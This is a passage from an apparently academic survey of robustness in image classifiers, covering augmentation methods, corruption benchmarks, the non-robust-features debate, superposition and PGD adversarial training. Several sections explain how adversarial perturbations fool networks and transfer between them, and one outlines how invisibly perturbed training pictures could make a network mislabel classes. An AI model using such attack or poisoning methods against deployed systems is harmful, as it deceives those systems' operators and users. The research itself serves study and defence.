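*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports the CIFAR-10 figures. Noise training raised average accuracy from 77% to 83%, but reduced the mean corruption error, with the ordinary network as the baseline, only from 100% to 98%. The second score improved less because it compares errors as ratios. Errors in fog nearly tripled, from 10% to 28%, which offset large gains on corruptions where the ordinary network had done badly. Seeing only one of the scores could therefore lead someone to conclude either that noise training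 is a clear success or that it achieves almost nothing.

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by *frequency*. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad, low-frequency ones that brighten a whole side of the picture to fine, high-frequency ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Photographs consist mostly of broad waves. Random noise contains all waves equally, so it has a larger share of fine ones than a photograph does. Fog and changes in contrast mainly affect the broad waves.

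A network that trains on noisy pictures therefore learns to ignore fine detail and rely more on broad patterns, which fog disturbs. It can make this shift because photographs contain several kinds of clue. Yin and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet photographs with all but the finest detail removed, and it got more than 50% right, although a person could see almost nothing in them. Another network got more than 30% right when the pictures looked like simple blobs of colour.

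To test the explanation, the researchers added noise made only of waves of certain widths. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network made fewer than half as many errors as the network trained with noise when the added noise contained only the broadest waves. The noise-trained network did far better when the noise contained only fine waves.

Adversarial training produced the same pattern. On ImageNet, Rusak and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-152 with added layers to remove noise. It classified 4.6% of foggy photographs correctly, compared with 49.1% for an ordinary ResNet-152.

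Frequency is not the whole explanation, because training on low-frequency noise made a network worse at classifying pictures with fog, which is also a low-frequency corruption. Yin and colleagues trained the network on noise in which every wave had the same average strength as in fog. Its accuracy on foggy pictures fell at every severity, from 96% to 91% in the lightest fog and from 74% to 46% in the heaviest. The researchers suggest that a network can do without fine detail, but not without the broad patterns that carry most of the information in a photograph. The noise also matched only the strength of the waves in fog, not the way they combine into a haze. Under either explanation, the frequency of a corruption is more useful for explaining the effects of noise training than for predicting the effects of other training.

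Training on a varied mixture of alterations worked better than training on noise. *AutoAugment* is a set of alterations selected by an automatic search to raise accuracy on unaltered pictures. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes, which overlap with the test, and trained on the rest. Average accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures was 86%. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary training for every corruption except pixelation, where it fell from 73% to 71%.

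### AugMix

The most influential method of this kind mixes several altered copies into one picture. Applying many alterations in a row gives variety, but the picture soon stops looking natural. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, avoided this by blending. Their procedure for a photograph of a cat is as follows:

1. Pick one to three simple alterations at random, such as a rotation, a shift or a reduction in the number of shades, and apply them one after another.
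2. Do this three times, always starting from the original, to get three altered cats.
3. Blend the three with random weights that add up to 1.
4. Blend the result with the original photograph, again in random proportions.

Training uses the original x and two such mixtures, x′ and x″. Let p, p′ and p″ be the network's probabilities for the ten or thousand classes on these three pictures. The loss is

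ℓ(p, y) + λ · JS(p, p′, p″)

The first term is the usual loss on the original picture with its label y. The second is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how far the three sets of probabilities differ from their average, and λ sets its weight. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 on the three pictures and "dog" the rest, the divergence is about 0.009, but it rises to 0.19 if the third probability drops to 0.3. The altered copies don't need labels, since the second term only compares the network's outputs on the three pictures and is lower when they agree.

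On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, AugMix reduced one network's error rate from 26.9% to 11.2%. Training on single chains of random alterations reduced it to 17.0%, blending the chains brought it down to 13.1%, and the consistency term accounted for the rest. On ImageNet-C, the mean corruption error fell from 80.6% to 68.4%. The error rate on unaltered photographs also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%. Rusak and colleagues measured AugMix at 50.4% accuracy on the twelve ImageNet-C corruptions other than noise, about three percentage points higher than with their own noise training.

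Hendrycks and colleagues left out of training every alteration found in ImageNet-C, including noise, blur, and changes of brightness and contrast. The gains therefore look like evidence that a network can learn to handle corruptions that were absent from its training.

### Similar corruptions in disguise

Leaving an alteration out of training by name may not be enough to keep its effect out. A photograph blended with slightly shifted copies of itself looks like one taken with a moving camera. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on pictures blended with altered copies of themselves, each with one type of alteration, and tested the networks on motion blur. Training with shifts and other geometric changes made the networks much better at classifying blurred pictures, but training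 with colour changes didn't help.

To measure similarity, they took a network with ordinary training and recorded the list of numbers in its last hidden layer, h(x), for a picture x. An alteration t changes this list, and its average change over a sample of pictures describes what the alteration does:

f(t) = average of [ h(t(x)) − h(x) ]

Two alterations are similar if their f values are close, even if they work quite differently on the pixels. The distance from a training scheme to a corruption c is then the distance to the scheme's closest alteration:

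d = min over a of ‖ f(a) − f(c) ‖

Here a runs over 100,000 random alterations from the scheme, and f(c) is averaged over many instances of the corruption. The measure uses the closest alteration rather than the average one because a few relevant examples are enough. In networks trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

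The researchers combined nine basic alterations in all 512 possible ways and trained a network with each combination. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the ranking by distance had a correlation above 0.6 with the ranking by error. The distance measure worked poorly for brightness, and it didn't predict how well AutoAugment would handle fog.

If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that don't resemble the old ones. Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions, including sparkles, checkerboards and ripples, and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the severities so that a network with ordinary training made about as many errors on the new set as on ImageNet-C, and they settled on the selection method before seeing how the augmentation methods performed. The table gives plain error rates on ImageNet photographs. Patch Gaussian adds noise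 to square patches of a picture, and DeepAugment alters pictures by disturbing a network that reproduces them.

| Training | Errors on ImageNet-C | Errors on the new set | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on the new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
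| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian about an eighth. The adversarial noise training of Rusak and colleagues keeps about 40%. (For that method and the last one in the table, Mintun and colleagues used ready-made networks with somewhat different training.)

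Results differed widely between corruptions. Much of the average gain came from a speckled noise similar to impulse noise, for which the similarity measure was probably inaccurate. No method helped much with inverse sparkles, where the ordinary network misclassified 76.7% of images and the best network 74.3%. Without the speckled noise and the checkerboard, the average error rate was 57.4% for the ordinary network, 57.3% with AutoAugment and 57.2% with Patch Gaussian, but still lower, at 54.3%, with AugMix.

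The drop seems specific to augmentation, rather than a result of the new set being harder for any good network. Mintun and colleagues tested five networks that owed their accuracy mainly to their design or to more training pictures. Three of them made fewer errors on the new set than on ImageNet-C, and the error rates of the other two were at most about one point higher.

These results partly reconcile the two sides of the earlier dispute. Training on altered pictures does help with new corruptions, but mostly with those that affect the network in a similar way to the alterations used in training. A broad mixture of alterations is more likely to include one that resembles a new corruption, which would explain why AugMix works better than training on noise. Mintun and colleagues recommend dividing corruptions the way pictures are divided, using some to develop a method and dissimilar ones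 for the final test.

### Training on pictures from the web

An alternative to designing alterations is to collect so many pictures that they already include most of what can go wrong. CLIP, the network trained on captioned pictures, did much better than networks trained on ImageNet when its makers tested it on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) ruled out the size of the training set, the captions and the training loss as explanations for the large gains. Replacing ImageNet's pictures with others from a collection called YFCC changed robustness substantially. The paper concludes that the choice of training pictures matters most, and that captions help mainly by making it easy to assemble a large collection.

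This conclusion concerns differences between real collections of pictures, but it may also apply to corruptions such as noise and blur. The web contains many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so a network trained on them may do well on ImageNet-C only because its training included similar distortions. In the 2018 result, networks likewise excelled at the distortions they had trained on.

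Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found many examples of such corruptions in LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. They also compared whole collections by the numbers that a CLIP network produces for their pictures, using a standard distance between two sets of pictures. ImageNet-C was at a distance of about 40 from LAION. They then designed six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web, and the resulting test set, LAION-C, was at a distance of about 70. The distortions are:

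- *mosaic*, which rebuilds the picture from small pictures of matching colour;
- *glitched*, which shifts strips of the picture and separates the colours;
- *vertical lines*, which redraws the picture as bent lines;
- *geometric shapes*, which covers it with circles, squares and stars;
- *stickers*, which pastes pieces of other pictures on top;
- *luminance checkerboard*, which makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.

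Some of these distortions destroy the textures that many networks rely on. Each distortion has five strengths, and the test again uses 16 everyday classes, which differ slightly from those used in 2018.

Nineteen people classified distorted pictures in a laboratory, giving 11,400 answers. They had 2.5 seconds to view each picture, more than twelve times as long as the participants in 2018, and could earn a bonus for good results. Li and colleagues compared the best person with the best of their networks at each strength of each distortion. The best network did far better than the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and the luminance checkerboard. People and networks were about equal on the other three distortions, though people beat every network on the strongest vertical lines.

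If anything, the comparison favours people. They gave only about 380 answers for each of the 30 combinations of distortion and strength, or 20 per person if everyone saw every combination equally often. The best of 19 scores on so few pictures probably includes some luck. The networks were tested on more than 4,000 pictures per combination, so luck affected their scores much less, although there were also more networks than people to choose from.

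A classifier that outperforms people may still have trouble with the new distortions. Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer that had been trained on two billion captioned pictures and then on ImageNet, and trained it further on pictures with the six distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
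| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |

This extra training raised the network's average accuracy over the six distortions from 57% to 88%, so most of the pictures it had previously got wrong still contained enough information for a correct answer. The 2018 networks did little better than chance on noise left out of their training, whereas the newer network, before the extra training, recognised more than half of the pictures under distortions it had probably never been trained on. Web-scale training seems to have made unfamiliar distortions much less damaging, though accuracy was still about 30 points lower than after training on those distortions directly.

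A network can match people's accuracy and still fail on different pictures. To measure this, researchers use *error consistency*, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a network each get 80% of the pictures right. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.5. If they fail on exactly the same pictures, κ is 1. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) treats agreement on errors as a stricter standard than equal accuracy, and concludes that networks are promising but not yet adequate as models of how people recognise objects.

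On LAION-C, κ between people and networks ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as in earlier work with older networks. Li and colleagues conclude that the best networks became more accurate without becoming more like people. They think these networks probably use the background as well as the object. That would help when stickers cover most of a dog but leave some of the surrounding grass visible.

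## Dogs labelled as cats: learning from patterns people do not notice

A person could also use the grass around a dog as a clue, but ordinary training doesn't limit a network to clues that people would recognise, because the loss measures only how well the network predicts the labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, that networks rely on these patterns to classify photographs correctly, and that a small perturbation can fool a network by changing them.

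### Patterns that predict the label but don't survive a small change

Ilyas and colleagues use the word *feature* for any number that one can calculate from a picture, such as a measure of how furry the animal is. Take two classes, with y = 1 for cats and y = −1 for dogs, and scale each feature f so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all pictures. A feature is then

- *useful* if E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero, which means that it tends to be higher for cats than for dogs;
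- *robustly useful* if E[ min y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ above zero, where the minimum is over all perturbations δ in the set Δ;
- *useful but non-robust* if it is useful but the second average is negative.

The second average is easy to work out when the feature is a weighted sum of pixel values. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that for an l2 budget ε it equals

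E[ y·f(x) ] − ε/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the pictures along the direction of the weights. Suppose two features both have a usefulness of 0.5, and the budget is 0.5. If σ is 5 for the first, its robust usefulness is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If σ is 0.2 for the second, the result is 0.5 − 2.5 = −2, so a well-chosen perturbation makes that feature point firmly to the wrong class. Ordinary training has no preference between the two.

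The tilted boundaries that Tanay and Griffin attributed to overfitting can also arise when a classifier learns a pattern that does help it tell cats from dogs. Suppose (with invented figures again) that cats average −1 and dogs +1 in a direction u, with a standard deviation of 1, and that they average −0.01 and +0.01 in an unrelated direction v, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses only u is right 84% of the time. One that answers "dog" when u + 100v is positive is right 92% of the time, but its boundary is 0.02 from an average cat instead of 1. This tilted classifier is the most accurate one possible in the example, so more training pictures would not remove the tilt.

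### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

To find out whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose a new label, such as "cat".
3. Perturb the picture in 100 small steps to make the network answer "cat", with an l2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, that is just over 2 of the 255 steps per pixel value.
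4. Put the result, which still looks like the same dog, into a new training set with the label "cat".
5. Train a new network on this set alone, and test it on ordinary test pictures with their correct labels.

In one version they chose the new labels at random, so about a tenth were correct by chance. In the other, every class got the label of the next class on the list, so all the birds were labelled "cat" and all the dogs "frog". They also ran both versions on nine groups of ImageNet animals. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

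| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. (The ImageNet column is harder to read, because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes that went into the nine groups.)

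The version with the next class's label is the more demanding test. Everything labelled "frog" in that training set has the shape of a dog, so a network that learned from shapes would call real dogs frogs and get nearly every test picture wrong. The new network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned a good deal from the patterns the perturbations added, and those patterns must also occur in real photographs of frogs.

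The 63.3% is weaker evidence. Suppose a plainly visible feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can move it by 0.1. With random labels, half of the pictures labelled "cat" are dogs, so the feature would average 0 across all the pictures with that label, but the perturbation raises the average to 0.1. A network can learn from this small shift because no larger difference cancels it. With swapped labels, every picture labelled "cat" is a dog and the feature averages −0.9, so the shift does not help. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training a simple linear classifier on ten features that are provably robust. The classifier reached 23.5% on ordinary test pictures after training on the random labels, but only 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the next class's labels.

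### Removing the fragile patterns

If non-robust features are why small alterations fool networks, an ordinary network trained on pictures without them should be more robust. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a "robustified" copy of CIFAR-10. They started with an adversarially trained network, which relies mostly on robust features, and recorded the numbers g(x) in its last hidden layer for a training picture x. Then they took an unrelated training picture and changed it step by step, with no limit on the size of the change, until its numbers were close to g(x). They gave the finished picture the label of x. It contains the features the robust network uses to recognise x, and the rest comes from the unrelated picture and does not help predict the label.

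As a control, they made a second copy the same way using an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on both copies without adversarial training.

| Training | Unaltered | l2 budget 0.25 | l2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, control copy | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robustified copy | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

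Changing only the pictures raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from under 5% to 48%, so the choice of training pictures matters. But changing the pictures helped much less than adversarial training, especially at the larger budget.

The gain also depends on the test. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. At the l2 budget of 0.5 they measured 18.9%, not far below the original figure. With an l-infinity budget of 4/255, two versions of the test gave 12.4% and 3.5%. That budget allows larger changes, with an l2 norm of up to 0.87, but the result still counts against the idea that cleaning the data is enough.

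### Why separate networks share the same weakness

Overfitting could not easily explain the transfer found in 2013. The transfer is less surprising if the fragile patterns really predict the label, because two networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of photograph will then learn many of the same patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether perturbations made for one network fool others because the networks rely on similar patterns. They perturbed pictures to fool a ResNet-50, labelled each picture as the next class in the list, and trained five types of network on them. If the explanation is right, the types that learn most from these pictures should rely on patterns similar to the ResNet-50's, and perturbations made for the ResNet-50 should fool them more often. The types that learned more were indeed fooled more often, although five types are few for a trend.

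### Adversarial examples that are "just bugs"

The paper drew so much comment that the online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to respond. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces six comments and notes that two of the commenters, both sceptical at first, successfully repeated the relabelling experiment.

One of the two was Preetum Nakkiran, who then built adversarial examples for which it fails. An ordinary attack lowers the loss of one network f for the wrong label t. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, added a second term to keep ten other networks right:

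ℓ(f; x + δ, t) + average over i of ℓ(fᵢ; x + δ, y)

The ten networks have the same design as f but started from different random weights. The search therefore avoids any pattern that they all associate with t and looks for a weakness that only f has. The table compares the two kinds of attack on CIFAR-10. For a new network trained on altered pictures with the next class's label, the last two columns give its accuracy on ordinary test pictures and how often it gave the next class's label instead.

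| Attack | Fools f | Fools a fresh network | Correct label | Next class's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, l-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, l2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, l2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled f almost every time, but they hardly ever fooled another network, and a new network trained on them learned nothing about real frogs. It learned to label things shaped like dogs "frog". Even in the l-infinity row for ordinary attacks, the new network followed the visible shapes more often than the hidden patterns.

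Nakkiran also constructed a problem that has no fragile patterns. Every picture is all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear classifier withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted even the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel could flip its answer for almost every test picture. The same network was robust after a single pass through the training set. Here the cause is overfitting, much as Tanay and Griffin had supposed.

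Replying in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that such "bugs" exist and say that they never meant to rule them out. They claim only that repairing every bug would still leave the adversarial examples that come from useful features. They also point out that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer to other networks, and that training on them doesn't teach a network to classify unaltered pictures, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared features. This seems right, and it makes the "bugs" less useful to an attacker who can neither inspect a network nor try out altered pictures on it, because such an attacker has to rely on transfer.

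Goh objected that the definition of useful, non-robust features also covers a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one, even though the useful part isn't fragile. The experiment that relabelled images with the next class's label rules out such mixtures as the main explanation. A perturbation could change only the useless part of a mixture, so the useful part would still indicate the original class, and the new network would learn to associate it with the wrong class. No one in the discussion had a definition that excludes such mixtures.

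Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the effect doesn't need altered pictures. A network trained on unaltered pictures with entirely wrong labels, taken from another model's mistakes, still did well on correctly labelled test pictures. The new network in the original experiment may therefore be copying the old one, but copying could make it accurate on real photographs only if the copied patterns predicted real labels. Engstrom and colleagues agree that a kind of copying takes place, and give the example of a model that has learned to link green backgrounds with frogs. It will mislabel a horse on grass as "frog", and a second model trained on this mistake learns the same link, which helps it recognise real frogs.

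By swapping the labels back, Nakkiran extended the relabelling result to training sets with correct labels. If the dog with the added frog pattern keeps the label "dog", a network that relies on the pattern will link it to "dog" and label real frogs as dogs. By this argument, someone who could change every CIFAR-10 training picture by an l2 norm of 0.5 could make the trained network give a neighbouring class's label 43.7% of the time, and a person who checked the training set would find nothing wrong with it.

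### Other kinds of training

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides predicting labels. They made robust and non-robust copies of CIFAR-10 by matching the hidden numbers of a robust or an ordinary network, as in the robustified dataset and its control. They then trained networks on each copy, once with the labels and once with each of three methods that don't use them. Contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture, masked modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion teaches it to remove noise. To measure what each network had learned, they trained a linear classifier on its outputs and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy reached when the network was trained the same way on the original pictures.

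The lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for the robust copy and 0.31 for the non-robust copy. On a dataset with 200 classes, the non-robust copy gave a ratio of 0.65 for training with labels, but only 0.14 for diffusion. Perturbations also transferred well between networks of different designs when both were trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design when only one was trained with labels.

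Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training, not real features of the pictures. Their measurements support the first claim better than the second. Each picture in the non-robust copy looks mostly like the unrelated picture it started from, with a faint pattern on top. A network trained to fill in missing patches gains little from the pattern and a lot from the unrelated picture, so it would probably neglect the pattern even if the pattern was a good guide to the class. Labels make the pattern worth learning. This agrees with Ilyas and colleagues, but it also means that the shared weakness comes from the data and the kind of training together.

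### Texture and hidden shapes

It is sometimes easy to see which clue has misled a network. In another experiment published in 2018, Geirhos and colleagues combined the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People see a cat, but networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify the image as an elephant. Hardly anything but an elephant has an elephant's skin, so texture is an excellent guide in ordinary photographs, and training a network only to match labels does not reward it for using the outline instead. Ilyas and colleagues mention that the same group made a version of ImageNet without texture information and found that it improved robustness to certain image corruptions.

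The elephant-skinned cat also shows that a classifier can use patterns regardless of what people consider important. It is not an example of a non-robust feature as defined above, because replacing a cat's fur with elephant skin is a very large change in either norm.

People may be able to recognise some of these hidden patterns. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that noise specific to each network obscures them. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, they averaged 2,700 perturbations, calculated using 270 networks and ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph. A single network's perturbation looks like static, but shapes such as the outline of a shark appeared in the averages. People who saw only an averaged perturbation, enhanced for viewing, picked the class of the original photograph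 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

The averaged perturbations also did more damage. With changes of 0.02 per pixel value, perturbations from one network reduced the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 63.3%, while the averaged ones reduced it to 13.2%. These attacks were designed to cause any wrong answer, and the shapes were mostly faint negatives of the object in the photograph, which lower its contrast. So at least some of the perturbations that transfer best act on patterns that people also use, though too weakly for people to notice.

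### Storing more features than there is room for

Some researchers who study the inside of networks look for the cause in how a network stores what it has learned. A layer's n output numbers are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, just as an image's pixel values are. In this field, a feature is usually a direction in that space, and the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. At most n directions can all be at right angles to one another, so if a layer uses more than n features, some of them have to overlap, which is called *superposition*.

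Overlap causes interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading of feature j as

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction. The first term is what the network should read, and the rest is interference. Suppose a "cat" feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each. An ordinary picture might contain two of them at a strength of 1, which adds 0.2 to the reading, and the network can learn to ignore readings that low. If a perturbation raises all 50 by just 0.2, it adds 1, as much as a real cat would. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear explanation of 2014, applied to features inside the network instead of pixels.

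Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 input values into 20 hidden numbers and then try to restore all 100. Each input value counts as one feature. When most of the values are usually zero, such a network can store many more than 20 features, because they rarely interfere with each other. This is called superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on inputs with different shares of zeros. The more features a network stored per hidden number, the more a small perturbation damaged its output, except for a dip where features pair up in exactly opposite directions. The influence also ran the other way, as adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per hidden number. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than that reduction would predict, so the arrangement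 of the features must matter as well.

In real image classifiers, researchers have tested only whether adversarial training affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition in a ResNet18. Nobody knows how to measure it directly either, so Gorton and Lewis used a stand-in. They trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild the ResNet18's hidden numbers from a few directions at a time, assuming that this is harder when many features overlap. The hidden numbers were easier to rebuild in ResNet18 networks adversarially trained with larger budgets. Less overlap would explain this, and Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation. But adversarial training might also make a network use fewer features, which would be easier to rebuild whether or not they used to interfere. A second finding fits the interference account more closely. In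 the last group of layers, an ordinary picture activated 126 of the autoencoder's features on average, and a picture altered by a strong attack activated 351, though a single-step attack barely changed the number.

Stevinson and colleagues worked out which perturbation should do the most damage. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence in total, so one can always check that a perturbation hasn't changed the right answer. A linear network has to pass all this through fewer hidden numbers than there are classes. If W turns the input into hidden numbers, and w_j and w_k are the directions for classes j and k, the best way to turn j into k is a perturbation proportional to

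Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

Perturbations found by an ordinary gradient search matched this formula closely. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. This match is largely expected, because in a linear network the gradient of one class's lead over another is exactly this expression. The result on transfer is more informative. The share of attacks that carried over between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. Interference could therefore explain both the perturbations that transfer and those, like Nakkiran's, that exploit the quirks of a single network.

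They also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and three other sets of pictures, usually with a deliberately narrow layer before the final scores, and report that successful attacks had the predicted structure. They say superposition is enough to produce adversarial examples but isn't necessary for them. They consider it the norm in current networks, and point out that a ResNet-18 for ImageNet calculates scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers. The directions for those classes can't all be at right angles to each other, but we can't infer from this how much the features in earlier layers overlap, or how much of a real classifier's weakness comes from that overlap.

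### Joining the two accounts

One account of why small alterations fool classifiers points to patterns that really predict the label, and the other to the way a network stores those patterns. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) links the two by proposing that adversarial training makes a network give up its non-robust features, so it has fewer to store and the remaining ones overlap less.

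Elimadi used the same kind of toy network, with 100 input values and 20 hidden numbers, but decided in advance which features would be robust by multiplying thirty of the values by 6 and the other seventy by 0.2. A small perturbation could then easily outweigh any of the seventy. The adversarially trained network kept only the thirty at all four levels of sparsity tested, while an ordinarily trained network kept all 100 at the two highest levels.

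The match is perfect partly because the test is easy. The attack's budget was 10% of the average size of an input, and the thirty strong values determine nearly all of that size. With these settings, the budget is an l2 norm of at least 0.9, while all the weak values in a typical input together have a norm of about 0.5 to 0.7. The attack could wipe out every weak feature at once, so keeping them was of little use. The network also had to restore its input rather than name a class, so "non-robust" here only means that a feature is faint. In the theory of Ilyas and colleagues, a non-robust feature also helps to predict the label, so a classifier benefits from keeping it. Elimadi acknowledges that the features only approximate the original definition and names real networks as the next step.

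## Training on the worst change: results on CIFAR-10 since 2017

Data augmentation lowers an average over altered copies, so a network can do well at it and still fail on the few copies that an attacker would choose. Adversarial training replaces that average with a maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on the output of a one-step search in 2014, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea the form that most later work uses. They look for weights w that make

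L_adv(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ max ℓ(w; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

small, where the maximum runs over every perturbation δ in the set Δ. This is a min-max problem. An inner search changes the picture to raise the loss, and the outer training changes the weights to lower it.

In the earlier example of a cat photographed at 1,000 frame positions, the average loss was low even though the classifier failed at one position. The maximum loss is 3, and training can lower it only by reducing the loss at that position.

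If we could calculate the maximum loss exactly, adversarial training would also produce proofs of robustness. Whenever the maximum loss for a picture is below 0.69 (−ln 0.5), the correct label keeps a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation. But no one can calculate this maximum exactly for a large network, so the results depend on how good the inner search is.

### One step of the inner search

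The usual search is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. It repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and cuts back any change that exceeds the budget:

1. Start from a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Calculate, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move each value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than ε away from the original, put it back at exactly ε. Return to step 2.

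In symbols, each round replaces δ with

clip( δ + α·sign(∇ₓ ℓ(w; x + δ, y)) )

where "clip" stands for step 4. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven rounds, a step of 2 and a budget of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. The table follows one pixel of the cat through one round, with invented numbers.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 37 | 200 |
| Change so far | +3 | −7 | +5 |
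| Direction that raises the loss | up | down | down |
| Change after a step of 2 | +5 | −9 | +3 |
| Change after cutting back to 8 | +5 | −8 | +3 |
| New value | 125 | 29 | 203 |

After the last round, training uses the altered cat like any other picture labelled "cat" and adjusts the weights to lower its loss. If the loss is smooth and the search has found a true maximum, Danskin's theorem shows that this also lowers the maximum loss, even though the worst perturbation may change when the weights do. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked training pictures fell steadily anyway.

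### The networks of 2017

Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. The table gives their network's accuracy under several attacks, all with a budget of 8/255 in the l-infinity norm.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on an ordinary network, then transferred | 86.0% |
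| PGD, 7 steps, on a second copy trained the same way, then transferred | 64.2% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

A robust accuracy of 45.8% was a large advance at the time. The table also shows how much robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. This network would have seemed almost immune if tested only with pictures made to fool an ordinary one.

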